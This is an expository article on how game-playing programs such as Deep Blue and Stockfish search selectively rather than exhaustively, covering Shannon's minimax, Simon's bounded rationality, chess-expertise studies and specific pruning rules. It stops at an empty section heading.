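# Superhuman game-playing programs as bounded heuristic searchers

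## Why perfect play is out of reach, and what Simon concluded from it

Computer programs play chess and Go far better than any human. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, in 2016. Neither game involves chance or hidden information, so every position has a correct assessment that a computer could in principle find by working through all the continuations. No computer can do this in practice, so the programs examine a tiny part of the possible games and estimate the rest.

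The American economist, psychologist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1916–2001) used chess for decades to study this problem. In the obituary *Herbert A. Simon*, Gobet writes that Simon's work centred on bounded rationality, the question of how people with limited processing capacity manage to make reasonable decisions. Chess suited this question because one can state exactly what a player with unlimited capacity would do, and then see how far a real player must depart from it.

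### The game tree and minimax

In chess two players, White and Black, take turns moving pieces on a board of 64 squares. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the opponent's king that the opponent cannot escape. A ply is one move by one player. The positions that can arise from the current one form a game tree, which has a branch for each legal move and each reply until every line ends in a win, a loss or a draw.

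Every line of play ends, because a rule makes the game a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, therefore concluded from the game theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern that in any position either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. The method for finding out which is called minimax. It scores each final position +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won, then works backwards. A position with White to move takes the highest value among its successors, since White will choose that one, and a position with Black to move takes the lowest. The value at the top of the tree is the result of perfect play.

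Shannon compared this to an existence theorem. In one of his examples, the rules of chess allow a player to pass, and White can then force at least a draw from the starting position. Either White has a winning first move, or White passes and Black faces the mirror image of a position from which White could not win. This proves that White can avoid losing, but it doesn't identify a good move. Some simpler games have a usable shortcut. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, one writes the size of each pile in binary, and if every column has an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play. Nobody knows such a formula for chess, and Shannon doubted that one exists.

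### The rules of Go

Go has only a few rules, which Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) set out in *Combinatorics of Go*. The board is a 19 by 19 grid of 361 points. Black starts, and the players take turns placing a stone on an empty point; stones never move afterwards. Adjacent stones of one colour form a string, and the empty points next to a string are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy string captures it and takes its stones off the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. No move may recreate an earlier position.

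Under the capture rule, a group enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is usually dead, and much of the skill in Go is telling early which groups will live. Under one common scoring system, each player counts their stones on the board and the empty points those stones surround. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5. The half point prevents ties. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and begins with handicap stones, which are extra stones on the board before White's first move.

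### Counting the games

Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives 30 × 30, or roughly 10³, possibilities. A game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which makes (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He wrote that a machine working through a million of them per second would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. His figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶ years, and even a machine a trillion times faster would need more than 10⁹⁴.

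A position appears in the tree once for every order of moves that leads to it, so assessing each position once and storing the answer would take less computation. Shannon put the number of positions at roughly 10⁴³, using a formula that covers only arrangements of all 32 pieces and so leaves out every position after the first capture. Tromp (2025) gives a better estimate in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10⁴⁴*. He numbered a set of 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ arrangements certain to contain every legal position, drew two million at random and, with helpers, determined whether a real game could reach each one. A little over 5 percent were reachable. Going through the legal positions once, at 10¹⁸ per second, would take about a billion times the age of the universe.

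Go is far larger. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹ arrangements, of which about 1.2 percent, or 2 × 10¹⁷⁰, are legal. Tromp and Farnebäck obtained the exact number in 2016 without listing the positions. They scanned the board point by point and kept only the information needed at the edge of the scanned area. Counting positions is far easier than assessing them. With about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 plies per game, the equivalent of Shannon's figure is around 10³⁶⁰. *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) reports that the number of games the rules permit, including pointless ones, exceeds a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

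Faster hardware helps little because the number of positions grows exponentially with search depth. A thousandfold gain in speed lets an exhaustive search look about two plies further in chess, where a position has roughly 30 legal moves and 30² is 900, and little more than one ply further in Go.

### Guessing who is ahead

Shannon's way out was to stop the search early and estimate. An evaluation function is a procedure that estimates who is winning without playing the game out. His illustrative version was

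f(P) = White's score − Black's score

Shannon's formula gives each side 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a bishop or a knight, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen and 200 for the king. It subtracts half a point for each structurally weak pawn, of which Shannon lists three kinds, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move the side has. He left room for further terms. A rook against a bishop and two pawns is level, since 5 − 3 − 2 = 0. The king is worth 200 so that no amount of other material can outweigh checkmate. Shannon called the smaller coefficients rough estimates and said that any such principle probably has counterexamples. The formula is a heuristic, a rule that usually helps but carries no guarantee.

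Minimax then uses these estimates as if they were final results. In Shannon's worked example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. If Black chooses the reply that is worst for White, White's moves lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. The choice is only as reliable as the estimates at the edge of the search, which can be badly wrong. If the search stops just after White has captured a queen and just before Black recaptures, White appears to be nine points ahead. Shannon therefore wanted to evaluate only quiet positions.

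Even a search of three moves by each side covers about 10⁹ positions, which would take over 16 minutes per turn at an optimistic one microsecond per position. Shannon thought a program that examines every line to a fixed depth, which he called type A, would be slow and weak. He preferred type B, which follows forcing lines further and skips moves that look pointless.

The usual measure of a player's strength, human or machine, is the Elo rating, which is based on game results. A player rated D points above an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, with a draw counted as half a point. Equally rated players are each expected to score 0.5, a player with a 200-point lead about 0.76, and one with a 400-point lead about 0.91. Only differences between ratings have meaning, so ratings from separate pools of players are not directly comparable. The best human chess players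 are rated a little above 2800.

### Two kinds of rationality

Simon distinguished two senses in which a choice can be rational. A choice is substantively rational if it is the best one for the chooser's goal, however the chooser reached it, and procedurally rational if the chooser reached it by a sensible method, given the time, information and computing capacity available. Simon and Schaeffer (1992) applied the distinction to chess in *The game of chess*, the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Game Theory*, and concluded that the only non-trivial theory of the game is a procedural one.

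A substantive theory of chess fits in one sentence: play a move that preserves the minimax value of the position. This is correct but does not help a player who cannot compute that value. Shannon had joked about the same point, describing two players of unlimited intellect, Mr. A and Mr. B, who survey the pieces before one resigns or they agree to a draw. Game-theoretic proofs such as the one about passing are hardly trivial, but they do not choose moves. Exact play is possible in some simple endgames. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo built a machine that always won with king and rook against a lone king, since explicit rules suffice there.

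A perfect assessment of a position has only three possible values: win, draw or loss. For a perfect player, a position is equally won whether checkmate is one move away or eighty. Shannon thought his evaluation function should have a continuous range, because being a queen ahead is an easy win and being a pawn ahead may be a very difficult one. That difference in difficulty exists only for players who make mistakes. An evaluation function therefore approximates the true value of a position and also indicates how likely a fallible player is to reach that result.

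### How chess masters choose

Strong human players were the obvious source for a procedural theory. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed positions to chess masters and asked them to find the best move while thinking aloud. In one session that Shannon cites, a master examined 16 lines, the longest nine plies deep, and 44 positions in all. A full search to nine plies would have covered about 2 × 10¹³ positions. Simon and Schaeffer report de Groot's general finding that grandmasters examine about 100 branches or fewer before they move.

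*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) summarizes de Groot's finding that masters look at about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but look at the right moves, while weaker players spend their time on the consequences of bad ones. The difference in which moves they consider must arise before the search begins.

De Groot found that masters who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could rebuild it almost perfectly, while players below master level did much worse. Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. On middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

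Chase and Simon concluded that masters have no better memory in general, but that years of practice have taught them to see familiar configurations, or chunks, of four or five pieces. About five chunks fit into short-term memory. They argued that recognizing these chunks also brings good moves to mind. The recall test shows that masters perceive structure, but the claim that they also choose their moves this way is an inference, though a plausible one.

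The random-board result was later corrected, partly by Simon himself. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was the three-player study of 1973. The advantage is small, about one piece per 400 Elo points, compared with about five on real positions. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, reported a moderate correlation between expertise and recall of random material across several fields. This fits the chunk theory, since a random board will contain a few familiar patterns by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will spot more of them.

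### Taking the first move that is good enough

A player finds candidate moves by recognition, but with limited time also needs a rule for when to stop looking. Simon's rule was satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) built this rule into a program, described in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, that considered moves one at a time and played the first whose value reached a set level.

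If the standard is 0 and the program examines moves worth −7, +1 and +5 in that order, it rejects −7, plays +1 and never discovers +5. Stopping early saves time. If three of 30 legal moves meet the standard and the moves come up in random order, the program examines about eight on average instead of 30, and the saving multiplies if the same rule applies at each level of the tree. Much depends on the order of the candidates and on the standard, since a standard set too high forces a full search and one set too low lets through poor moves.

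The program did not play well, as Gobet acknowledges, but it let Simon state precisely ideas he had previously expressed only in words. A later program, MATER, found fairly complex checkmates with a narrow search that kept giving check and preferred moves that left the opponent few replies. Checkmates suit this kind of search because forcing moves limit the replies it has to consider.

Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years. When Deep Blue did so thirty years late, he was pleased that his prediction had come true but, Gobet writes, disappointed that the program had won by brute force instead of heuristic search. But the game tree was too large even for Deep Blue, which had to stop far short of the end of most lines and rely on an evaluation function there. Its brute force was still a long way from minimax over the whole game. This leaves open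 which part of such a machine makes it strong, and whether the programs that beat every human do so by getting close to exhaustive optimization or by searching selectively with fallible guesses.

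## How chess engines decide what not to search

Chess engines leave out most of the game tree through exact pruning and forward pruning. Exact pruning skips a branch only when the scores already found prove that the branch cannot change the result of the search. Forward pruning skips a branch or searches it less deeply because it looks unpromising, so it can miss the best move. An engine that used only exact pruning would be a faster version of Shannon's type A program, which examines every line to a fixed depth. The claim that engines search selectively by guesswork therefore depends on forward pruning.

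Both kinds are easy to inspect in Stockfish, a free, open-source engine developed by volunteers. Its developers say that Stockfish 18 beats any human even on old hardware and that the newest version, Stockfish 19, consistently wins engine championships. The search rules contain dozens of numerical constants that the developers keep adjusting. The ones below come from the 2025 code.

### Alpha-beta pruning

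Alpha-beta pruning finds the minimax value without needing the score of every position at the end of the search. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) illustrates it with a three-ply tree with two moves in each position. White chooses between moves A and B, Black replies, and White moves again. The evaluation function then scores the eight resulting positions from White's side.

| White's move | Black's reply | Scores after White's two possible next moves | Value of the reply |
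|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 5, 4 | 5 |
| A | A2 | 6, 1 | 6 |
| B | B1 | 9, 7 | 9 |
| B | B2 | 3, 2 | 3 |

White takes the higher score in each row, and Black picks the reply with the lower value. Move A is therefore worth 5 and move B is worth 3, so White plays A. Plain minimax reads all eight scores to get this result.

Alpha-beta goes through the table from the top. It reads 5 and 4, so reply A1 gives White 5. Then it reads the 6 under A2. White can get at least 6 after A2, so Black will prefer A1, which holds White to 5. Move A is therefore worth 5 whatever the other score in A2's row is, and the algorithm skips that score. If it were 1,000 instead of 1, A2 would be even worse for Black, and if it were −1,000, White would take the 6. The algorithm still has to read all four scores under move B, so it reads seven of the eight in total.

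The order of the rows greatly affects how many scores the algorithm reads. If B2 came before B1, the algorithm would read 3 and 2 and find that Black can hold White to 3 after move B. Move A already guarantees White 5, so no score under B1 could make move B the better choice. The algorithm would skip both the 9 and the 7 and read only five scores.

The algorithm keeps track of two numbers, alpha and beta. Engines usually score each position from the perspective of the side to move. Alpha is then the score that this side can already guarantee elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the score that the opponent can already hold it to. Once a position's value reaches beta, the opponent will avoid the position, so the engine can stop searching it. Programmers call this a cutoff. The forward-pruning rules described later all compare scores with alpha or beta.

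An engine can save a little more by first checking only whether a move beats the best one found so far. After White has secured 5 with move A, the engine needs B's exact value only if B is better than 5. It reads the 9 under B1, sees that this reply does not refute B, and goes straight on to B2, where 3 and 2 show that B is no better than 5. With the moves in their original order, this takes six scores instead of seven. If B had turned out better, the engine would have had to search it again to find its exact value. Marsland notes that chess programs generally gain from this method, and Stockfish uses it for nearly every move after the first.

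Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as a minimax search to the same depth with the same evaluation function. The skipped branches provably cannot change that answer, but the evaluation function's scores are still estimates.

### The best case, and why the order of moves matters

There is a limit to what alpha-beta can save. For a tree with W moves in each position and a depth of D plies, the smallest number of final positions that it must score is

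W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. Marsland credits the most elegant proof to Knuth and Moore (1975).

The small tree shows where the formula comes from. Establishing the result, 5, takes two proofs. Proving that White can get at least 5 requires one good move for White in each position and every possible reply by Black, which uses the scores 5 and 6. Proving that White can get no more than 5 requires one good reply for Black and every possible move by White, which uses 5, 4, 3 and 2. Both proofs use the score 5, so the total number of scores needed is 2 + 4 − 1 = 5.

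A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so a full eight-ply tree would end in 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, positions. Alpha-beta must examine at least three million of them, about twice the square root of the total. In this best case, each further ply multiplies the work by about 6 (the square root of 35) instead of 35, so the same computing effort reaches about twice as deep.

Alpha-beta comes near the minimum number of positions it must search only if the engine usually tries the best move first, or at least a move good enough to cause a cutoff. In the worst order, it skips nothing. The engine doesn't know the best move before it searches, so it has to guess. Many programs try captures first, because a capture often refutes a bad move. They also record which moves caused cutoffs elsewhere in the tree and try them early when they are legal again. In one version, the history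 heuristic, the program keeps a table for each side with a count for every pair of starting and destination squares.

These are heuristics too, but harmless ones. If the guess is wrong, the engine wastes time and still gets the right minimax value.

### Iterative deepening and the transposition table

The best source of good guesses is an earlier, shallower search. Engines search the position to one ply, then start again and search to two plies, then three, and so on until time runs out. Each round begins with the best line from the previous round. This method, called iterative deepening, also means the engine always has a move ready when its time is up.

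Early programmers were surprised to find that searching to each depth in turn often took less time than going directly to the final depth. With perfect move ordering, the rounds from one to seven plies score about 1.7 million final positions in total, compared with 3.0 million for the eighth round alone. The earlier rounds therefore add about half as much work again, but a badly ordered eight-ply search could take thousands of times more work than a well-ordered one.

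The engine records the positions it has searched in a large transposition table. The name comes from transpositions, different orders of moves that lead to the same position. Each entry holds the best move, the score, the depth of the search behind the score, and whether the score is exact or an upper or lower bound. To find entries quickly, the program assigns a random number to every combination of piece and square and combines the numbers for all pieces on the board into one key. After a move, it only has to update the key for the pieces affected.

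When a position comes up again, the engine can skip searching it if it has a stored score from a search at least as deep as the one it needs now. If the stored search was too shallow, the engine still tries the stored best move first. The *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development*, an unsigned developers' manual, estimates that better move ordering helps about seven times as much as skipping searches. It also reports that the stored move matches the new search's choice about 85 percent of the time at one ply and 69 percent at 20 plies or more. These are rough figures from a weak source, but they suggest that the ordering is good, though far from perfect.

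Marsland counts the reuse of stored scores as exact pruning. It is exact in principle, but the fifty-move rule introduces a small error. A position can be winning early in the fifty-move count and drawn near the end of it, while the table of stored scores treats both cases as one position. Stockfish therefore ignores stored scores once 90 of the 100 plies allowed without a capture or pawn move have passed. A comment in the code describes this as a partial workaround.

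### Null-move pruning

Forward pruning had a poor reputation when Marsland wrote his survey. He considered the methods of the time unreliable and without theoretical basis, and generally advised against them, though he thought sound versions might exist. The usual design searched only the few most promising moves in each position, so one wrong decision near the top of the tree could permanently remove the key move. Modern engines prune far more, but their most important pruning rules require a quick search first as a test.

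In null-move pruning, the engine lets the side to move pass (a "null move", which the rules of chess forbid) and then searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If the score still reaches beta even though the opponent has had two moves in a row, a real move would presumably do at least as well, so the engine cuts off the position without trying any real moves.

Stockfish applies the rule only where it expects a cutoff, where its evaluation of the position is already high enough, and where the opponent's last move was not itself a null move. The depth of the test search is the remaining depth minus R, with

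R = min((evaluation − beta) / 232, 6) + depth / 3 + 5

and the program drops the fraction in each division. Suppose that 15 plies remain and the evaluation is 150 points above beta, in Stockfish's internal units. R is then 0 + 5 + 5 = 10, and the engine searches five plies instead of fifteen. Even if each extra ply multiplied the work by only 1.5, the test would cost about a sixtieth of the full search.

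The rule fails in zugzwang, where every available move makes things worse and the player would rather pass. Chess players name squares by column (a to h) and row (1 to 8, counted from White's side). In one example, White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, Black has a king on e8, and it is Black's turn.

Black has only one legal move, king to f7. White replies king to d7, and the pawn then reaches the last row and becomes a queen, which wins. But if Black could pass, White would have to move. King to e6 is the only move that keeps the pawn guarded, and it leaves Black with no legal move while not in check, which is stalemate and therefore a draw. Any other king move loses the pawn. The null-move search therefore scores Black's lost position as a draw, and whenever a draw is enough to reach beta, the rule cuts off on a false score.

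Null-move pruning's errors in zugzwang seem more serious than *The All-Important Null-Move*, an introduction for game programmers, suggests. It plays them down because the side in zugzwang is usually lost anyway, but an engine that mistakes such a loss for a draw may walk into it or miss the chance to force it on an opponent, and zugzwang often decides endings with only kings and pawns. Stockfish never passes for a side that has only its king and pawns, which covers the position above. When at least 16 plies remain, it also confirms a cutoff with a second search of the same reduced depth, which starts with real moves and keeps null-move pruning off for most of the way. With fewer plies remaining, it can still miss a zugzwang that involves other pieces, until later rounds of iterative deepening go deep enough to trigger the second search.

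### Late move reductions

Since an engine tries its most promising moves first, the moves late in the list are usually bad. With late move reductions, the engine searches the first move to full depth and the later ones to a reduced depth, checking only whether any of the later ones beats alpha. If one does, the engine searches it again to full depth.

Stockfish can reduce the search depth from the second move onwards whenever at least two plies remain. It calculates the reduction from a table of logarithms, so the reduction grows more and more slowly as the remaining depth and the move's place in the list increase. It then makes adjustments, such as reducing a move less if it has often worked well elsewhere in the tree, or reducing a quiet move (one that captures nothing) more if the best move in the transposition table is a capture. If a move does much better than expected in its reduced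 search, Stockfish can search it again one ply deeper than normal.

If each ply doubles the work and the engine searches 34 of 35 moves three plies short, each of those searches takes an eighth of the work of a full one. Together they take about as much work as four full searches instead of 34. In practice the engine has to repeat a few of the shortened searches at full depth.

The errors are mostly good moves that the engine dismisses, because it searches a move again at full depth only if the short search makes it look good. A six-ply search of a sacrifice that loses a knight now and wins the game nine plies later will show only the lost knight. Later rounds search the same move more deeply, so the engine will often find the sacrifice eventually, but it may have to move before then. The *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development* puts the success rate of these reductions at 88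 to 97 percent, depending on the type of position.

### Futility pruning

Some other rules skip moves without a test search. Futility pruning, for example, is based on the idea that quiet moves seldom improve a position much, according to the documentation page *General terms*. If the evaluation is far below alpha with only a few plies left, a quiet move will probably not make up the difference.

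Stockfish's version adds a margin to the evaluation and skips the quiet move if the sum is no higher than alpha. Once the engine has a best move, the margin is usually 48 points plus 116 for each ply it would otherwise search after the reduction. With three such plies the margin is 48 + 348 = 396, so the engine skips the move if the evaluation is at least 396 points below alpha. The rule applies only when fewer than 12 such plies remain and the side to move is not in check.

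The same idea works in the other direction. If the evaluation exceeds beta by roughly 110 points per remaining ply, the engine treats the position as a cutoff without searching it. It reduces this margin when the side to move has been improving its position.

A related rule, late move pruning, skips all remaining quiet moves once the engine has tried a certain number of moves. The limit is 3 + d² moves, where d is the number of plies left, or half that if the evaluation has not risen since the same side's previous turn. With three plies left the limit is 12 or 6. With seven plies left it is 52 or 26, so the rule has little effect when many plies remain.

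Futility pruning has a large effect near the edge of the search tree, where most positions are. The unsigned guide estimates that about 55 percent of evaluations take place with at most one ply remaining. The drawback is that the engine can miss a quiet move with a serious threat behind it, such as one that prepares an unstoppable checkmate. According to comments in the Stockfish code, the depth limits on these rules are there largely because of checkmates. The guide puts the accuracy of futility pruning at 94 to 95 percent, against about 99.5 percent for null-move pruning. Most wrong cutoffs occur in branches that would not have affected the final choice, so this does not mean that one search in twenty ends in a mistake.

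### Quiescence search and the horizon effect

Other rules make the search go deeper. Shannon advised evaluating only quiet positions, so when the planned depth runs out, engines switch to a quiescence search, which looks mainly at captures. The side to move can either accept the current evaluation or try a capture, and the search ends when neither side has a capture that helps. If White's queen has just taken a pawn that Black's rook defends, the plain evaluation puts White a pawn ahead. The quiescence search finds the recapture and puts White eight points behind, because White gains a pawn worth one point and loses a queen worth nine.

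This keeps the search small but leaves out quiet threats. Marsland identifies forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and checkmate threats as weak points.

A more persistent problem is the horizon effect, which Marsland traces to work by Hans Berliner in 1973. An engine that faces an unavoidable loss can often delay it with moves that force a reply. If the delay pushes the loss beyond the depth of the search, the engine misses the loss and treats the delaying moves as a solution. Marsland gives an example, based on a study by Kaindl, in which one side sacrifices a row of pawns by moving them one by one into the path of a bishop.

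White has a king on g1 and a bishop on b2. Black has a king on g7, a queen on h8 and pawns on c4, d5 and e6. The bishop is checking the king, and the queen is behind the king on the same diagonal. If the king moves to g8, the bishop takes the queen and the king takes the bishop. That leaves Black with three connected pawns against a bare king, which is an easy win.

Suppose a simple engine looks two plies ahead, then examines only captures, and counts material with Shannon's values. It scores the king move at +3 for Black, who would be left with three pawns. If Black instead blocks the check by moving the pawn from c4 to c3, the bishop takes the pawn, again with check, and the search ends because Black has no capture. Black still has a queen and two pawns against a bishop, which is 9 + 2 − 3 = +8, so the engine gives up the pawn. Next turn it compares +2 with +7 and gives up the d-pawn, and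 after that it compares +1 with +6 and gives up the e-pawn. Black then has nothing left to block with. The king moves, the bishop takes the queen, and the king takes the bishop, leaving only the two kings and turning a win into a draw.

Searching deeper only pushes the problem further out. With this evaluation, any search of up to six plies starts by giving up the first pawn, and it takes seven plies to find that the queen is lost in every line. With more pawns to give up, seven plies would not be enough either. Marsland thought in 1991 that every program suffered from the effect to some degree, though programs with more sophisticated quiescence search suffered less.

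Pruning does not cause the mistakes here. Plain minimax to the same depth would play the same moves, because exact pruning does not change the result of a truncated search.

### Extending forced lines

The natural remedy is to search further where the play is forced, as Shannon proposed for his type B program and as de Groot saw human players do. One long-standing rule adds a ply whenever one side is in check. Marsland and Björnsson describe this rule as widely recognized in *Variable Depth Search*, but write that programmers really wanted to extend the search whenever a player has only one sensible move.

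Stockfish uses singular extensions to search a move more deeply when it is much better than the alternatives. When the transposition table holds a best move with a good score, the engine searches all the other moves to about half the normal depth and checks whether any comes near that score. If none does, the stored move is singular, and the engine searches it one to three plies deeper. With 12 plies left, the alternatives must typically fall short by at least 13 points, a small margin compared with the hundreds of points in the futility rules. To limit these extensions, the engine allows them only up to twice the depth of the current round.

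The test for extending a search can also cut it short. If some other move reaches beta in the half-depth search, at least two moves seem good enough for a cutoff, so Stockfish stops searching the position. This is a form of forward pruning, and like late move reductions it can go wrong because a shallower search may misjudge a move.

### How much of the tree is left

The effective branching factor measures the combined effect. It is the number of moves per position that would produce the same amount of work without pruning. If a search to depth D examines N positions, the factor is N^(1/D). The Stockfish project's page *Useful data* lists the number of positions that successive versions examined from the starting position. The table compares the figures for Stockfish 17 with the minimum for exact alpha-beta with 35 moves per position.

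| Depth in plies | Minimum for exact alpha-beta | Positions examined by Stockfish 17 | Effective branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 3,634 | 2.27 |
| 20 | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | 631,058 | 1.95 |
| 30 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 6,276,969 | 1.68 |
| 40 | 1.5 × 10³¹ | 41,399,955 | 1.55 |
| 50 | 8.0 × 10³⁸ | 422,735,554 | 1.49 |

An effective branching factor of 1.49 is far below the roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position, and also below the factor of about 6 that alpha-beta achieves at its best. From depth 20 to depth 50, each additional ply increased the work by only about 24 percent on average.

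These are single searches from the starting position, which has only 20 legal moves. But even with 20 legal moves in every position, the exact minimum at ten plies would be 6.4 million positions, more than a thousand times what Stockfish examined. The formula also counts a position again for each order of moves that leads to it, so an exact search with a transposition table could examine fewer positions than the listed minimum. It could hardly reduce the count by a factor of 10³⁰, which is the gap at depth 50. At 500 million positions per second, the speed that Stockfish's developers quote for the largest machines, searching the exact minimum at that depth would take about 5 × 10²² years. Forward pruning has to account for nearly all of the gap.

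Stockfish's search depth is a nominal figure because, as the Chess Programming Wiki's *Depth* page explains, extensions, pruning and reductions make the tree uneven. In a search to depth 50, the engine follows a few lines well beyond 50 plies and abandons most long before that. The same depth also means different things in different versions. Stockfish 10 examined about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49, partly because it followed lines that the newer version cuts short.

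## Speed or selectivity: what made chess programs strong

Stockfish skips nearly all the positions that an exhaustive search would examine, yet people commonly say that computers mastered chess by brute force. Simon explained Deep Blue's victory this way, and the history of chess programs gives the view considerable support. From the late 1970s, programs that examined every move to a fixed depth beat programs that examined only a few promising ones, and faster computers made the exhaustive programs even stronger.

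### Shannon's two strategies

Shannon's type A program searches every line to a fixed depth. His type B program improves on it with one rule for when to stop searching a line and another for which moves to search. It follows each line for at least two moves and at most about ten, stopping within that range once no piece is under serious attack and neither side has a threatening check. It scores each move before searching it, giving high scores to checks, captures and attacks on major pieces, middling scores to defensive moves and low scores to most other moves. The required score rises with depth, so the program considers all of its own first moves, only the more forceful replies, and fewer and fewer moves after that.

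Shannon thought it was dangerous to judge moves in advance. A move that leaves a piece open to capture looks like a blunder, but it is often very strong because the opponent cannot safely take the piece. He still expected type B programs to play a fairly strong game at about human speed. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's page *Claude Shannon*, type B programs were more popular until the 1970s, when type A programs gained enough processing power and efficient enough search algorithms to overtake them.

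### Full-width programs take over

Type A programs with alpha-beta pruning are called full-width, because they skip a move only when it provably cannot affect the search result. The full-width program Chess 4.0, from Northwestern University, was the favourite at the first World Computer Chess Championship in 1974, but it lost to a selective program called Chaos, and the Soviet program Kaissa took the title. Chess 4.6 won the next championship in 1977 and then beat Kaissa in an exhibition match. Both programs were running on faster computers by then, and Marsland attributed the result to Chess 4.6 having had much more development and testing.

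Belle and Chaos tied for first place in the third championship in 1980, and Belle won the play-off convincingly. Belle had special circuits for tracking and evaluating positions, while Chaos was one of the few selective programs left. Marsland called Belle's win perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. It is weak evidence by itself, since Chaos had done just as well over the whole tournament.

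Other programmers had similar experiences. Blitz, for example, originally discarded some moves in every position, but the time saved was often not worth the risk of missing a good move. When its programmers moved it to a Cray supercomputer, they could search every move and still keep much of the program's chess knowledge. Cray Blitz became world champion in 1983.

A rough calculation shows why the risk was so high. If a program's selection rule throws out the best move on 5 percent of its turns, the program has only about a 13 percent chance of getting through a 40-move game without losing a best move this way (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). Many of these errors would be harmless, but one can be enough to lose the game.

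### What a faster computer buys

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in ratings. The Deep Blue team had estimated a gain of about 200 points per tenfold increase in speed when planning its hardware. In the best case, exact alpha-beta search needs about six times as much work for each extra ply, so by these figures an extra ply is worth roughly 160 to 190 points, enough for an expected score of over 70 percent.

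Programs improved while computers got faster, so comparing ratings with computing power alone attributes software gains from the same period to hardware. The 88 percent figure therefore does not mean that software contributed only 12 percent.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Sutton (2019) argued that AI researchers tend to build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use ever more computing power eventually win by a large margin. Chess was one of his examples. He wrote that massive, deep search defeated Kasparov, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had worked on methods based on human understanding of the game. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people played chess.

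Sutton's account of the 1970s and 1980s agrees with that of Marsland, who wrote that almost every method proposed by reputable AI experts had failed. But Sutton's argument is about what programmers should build into a system, and it doesn't settle how much of the tree a program should examine. He names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and a search that skips most branches can also keep improving this way.

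### Deep Blue

Deep Blue is the strongest case for brute force. Its 480 specialized processors examined about 200 million positions per second, while *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) put Kasparov's rate at two per second. At three minutes per move, a normal average in serious games, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions. Even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta has to score about 3.7 billion final positions to cover twelve plies and 66 billion to cover thirteen, so Deep Blue could examine every line for only about six moves by each side, in a game that typically lasts forty.

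Deep Blue's designers relied on more than speed. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) lists a strong emphasis on search extensions and a complex evaluation function among the reasons for the machine's victory over Garry Kasparov, along with its chess chip and massively parallel hardware. The extensions made the machine less vulnerable to errors in its evaluation.

Search extensions are selective, but they do not carry the same risk as discarding moves. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, calls a search sound to a given depth if no position it skipped within that depth could change the result. Extensions preserve soundness because they add positions beyond the basic depth without changing the search within it. They take time that the machine could have spent searching all moves slightly deeper, and Deep Blue's designers chose to spend some of that time on particular lines.

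Deep Blue's evaluation function relied on extensive chess knowledge. Besides the piece values, pawn structure and mobility in Shannon's formula, such programs consider king safety. The Deep Blue team also emphasized tempo, which Regan explains as the ability to make threats and moves that improve one's position. In ordinary software, every extra factor slows the search, but special circuits can calculate many factors at once, so Deep Blue used part of its hardware to apply more chess knowledge instead of searching deeper.

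In a reply to Sutton's essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen agreed that Deep Blue was a triumph of massive search but said it was also a triumph of expert chess knowledge. Some of that knowledge came from expert analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost. Nielsen's description seems fairer, but it does not refute Sutton, who expects built-in knowledge to help in the short term. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and beat Stockfish.

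### Old and new programs on equal hardware

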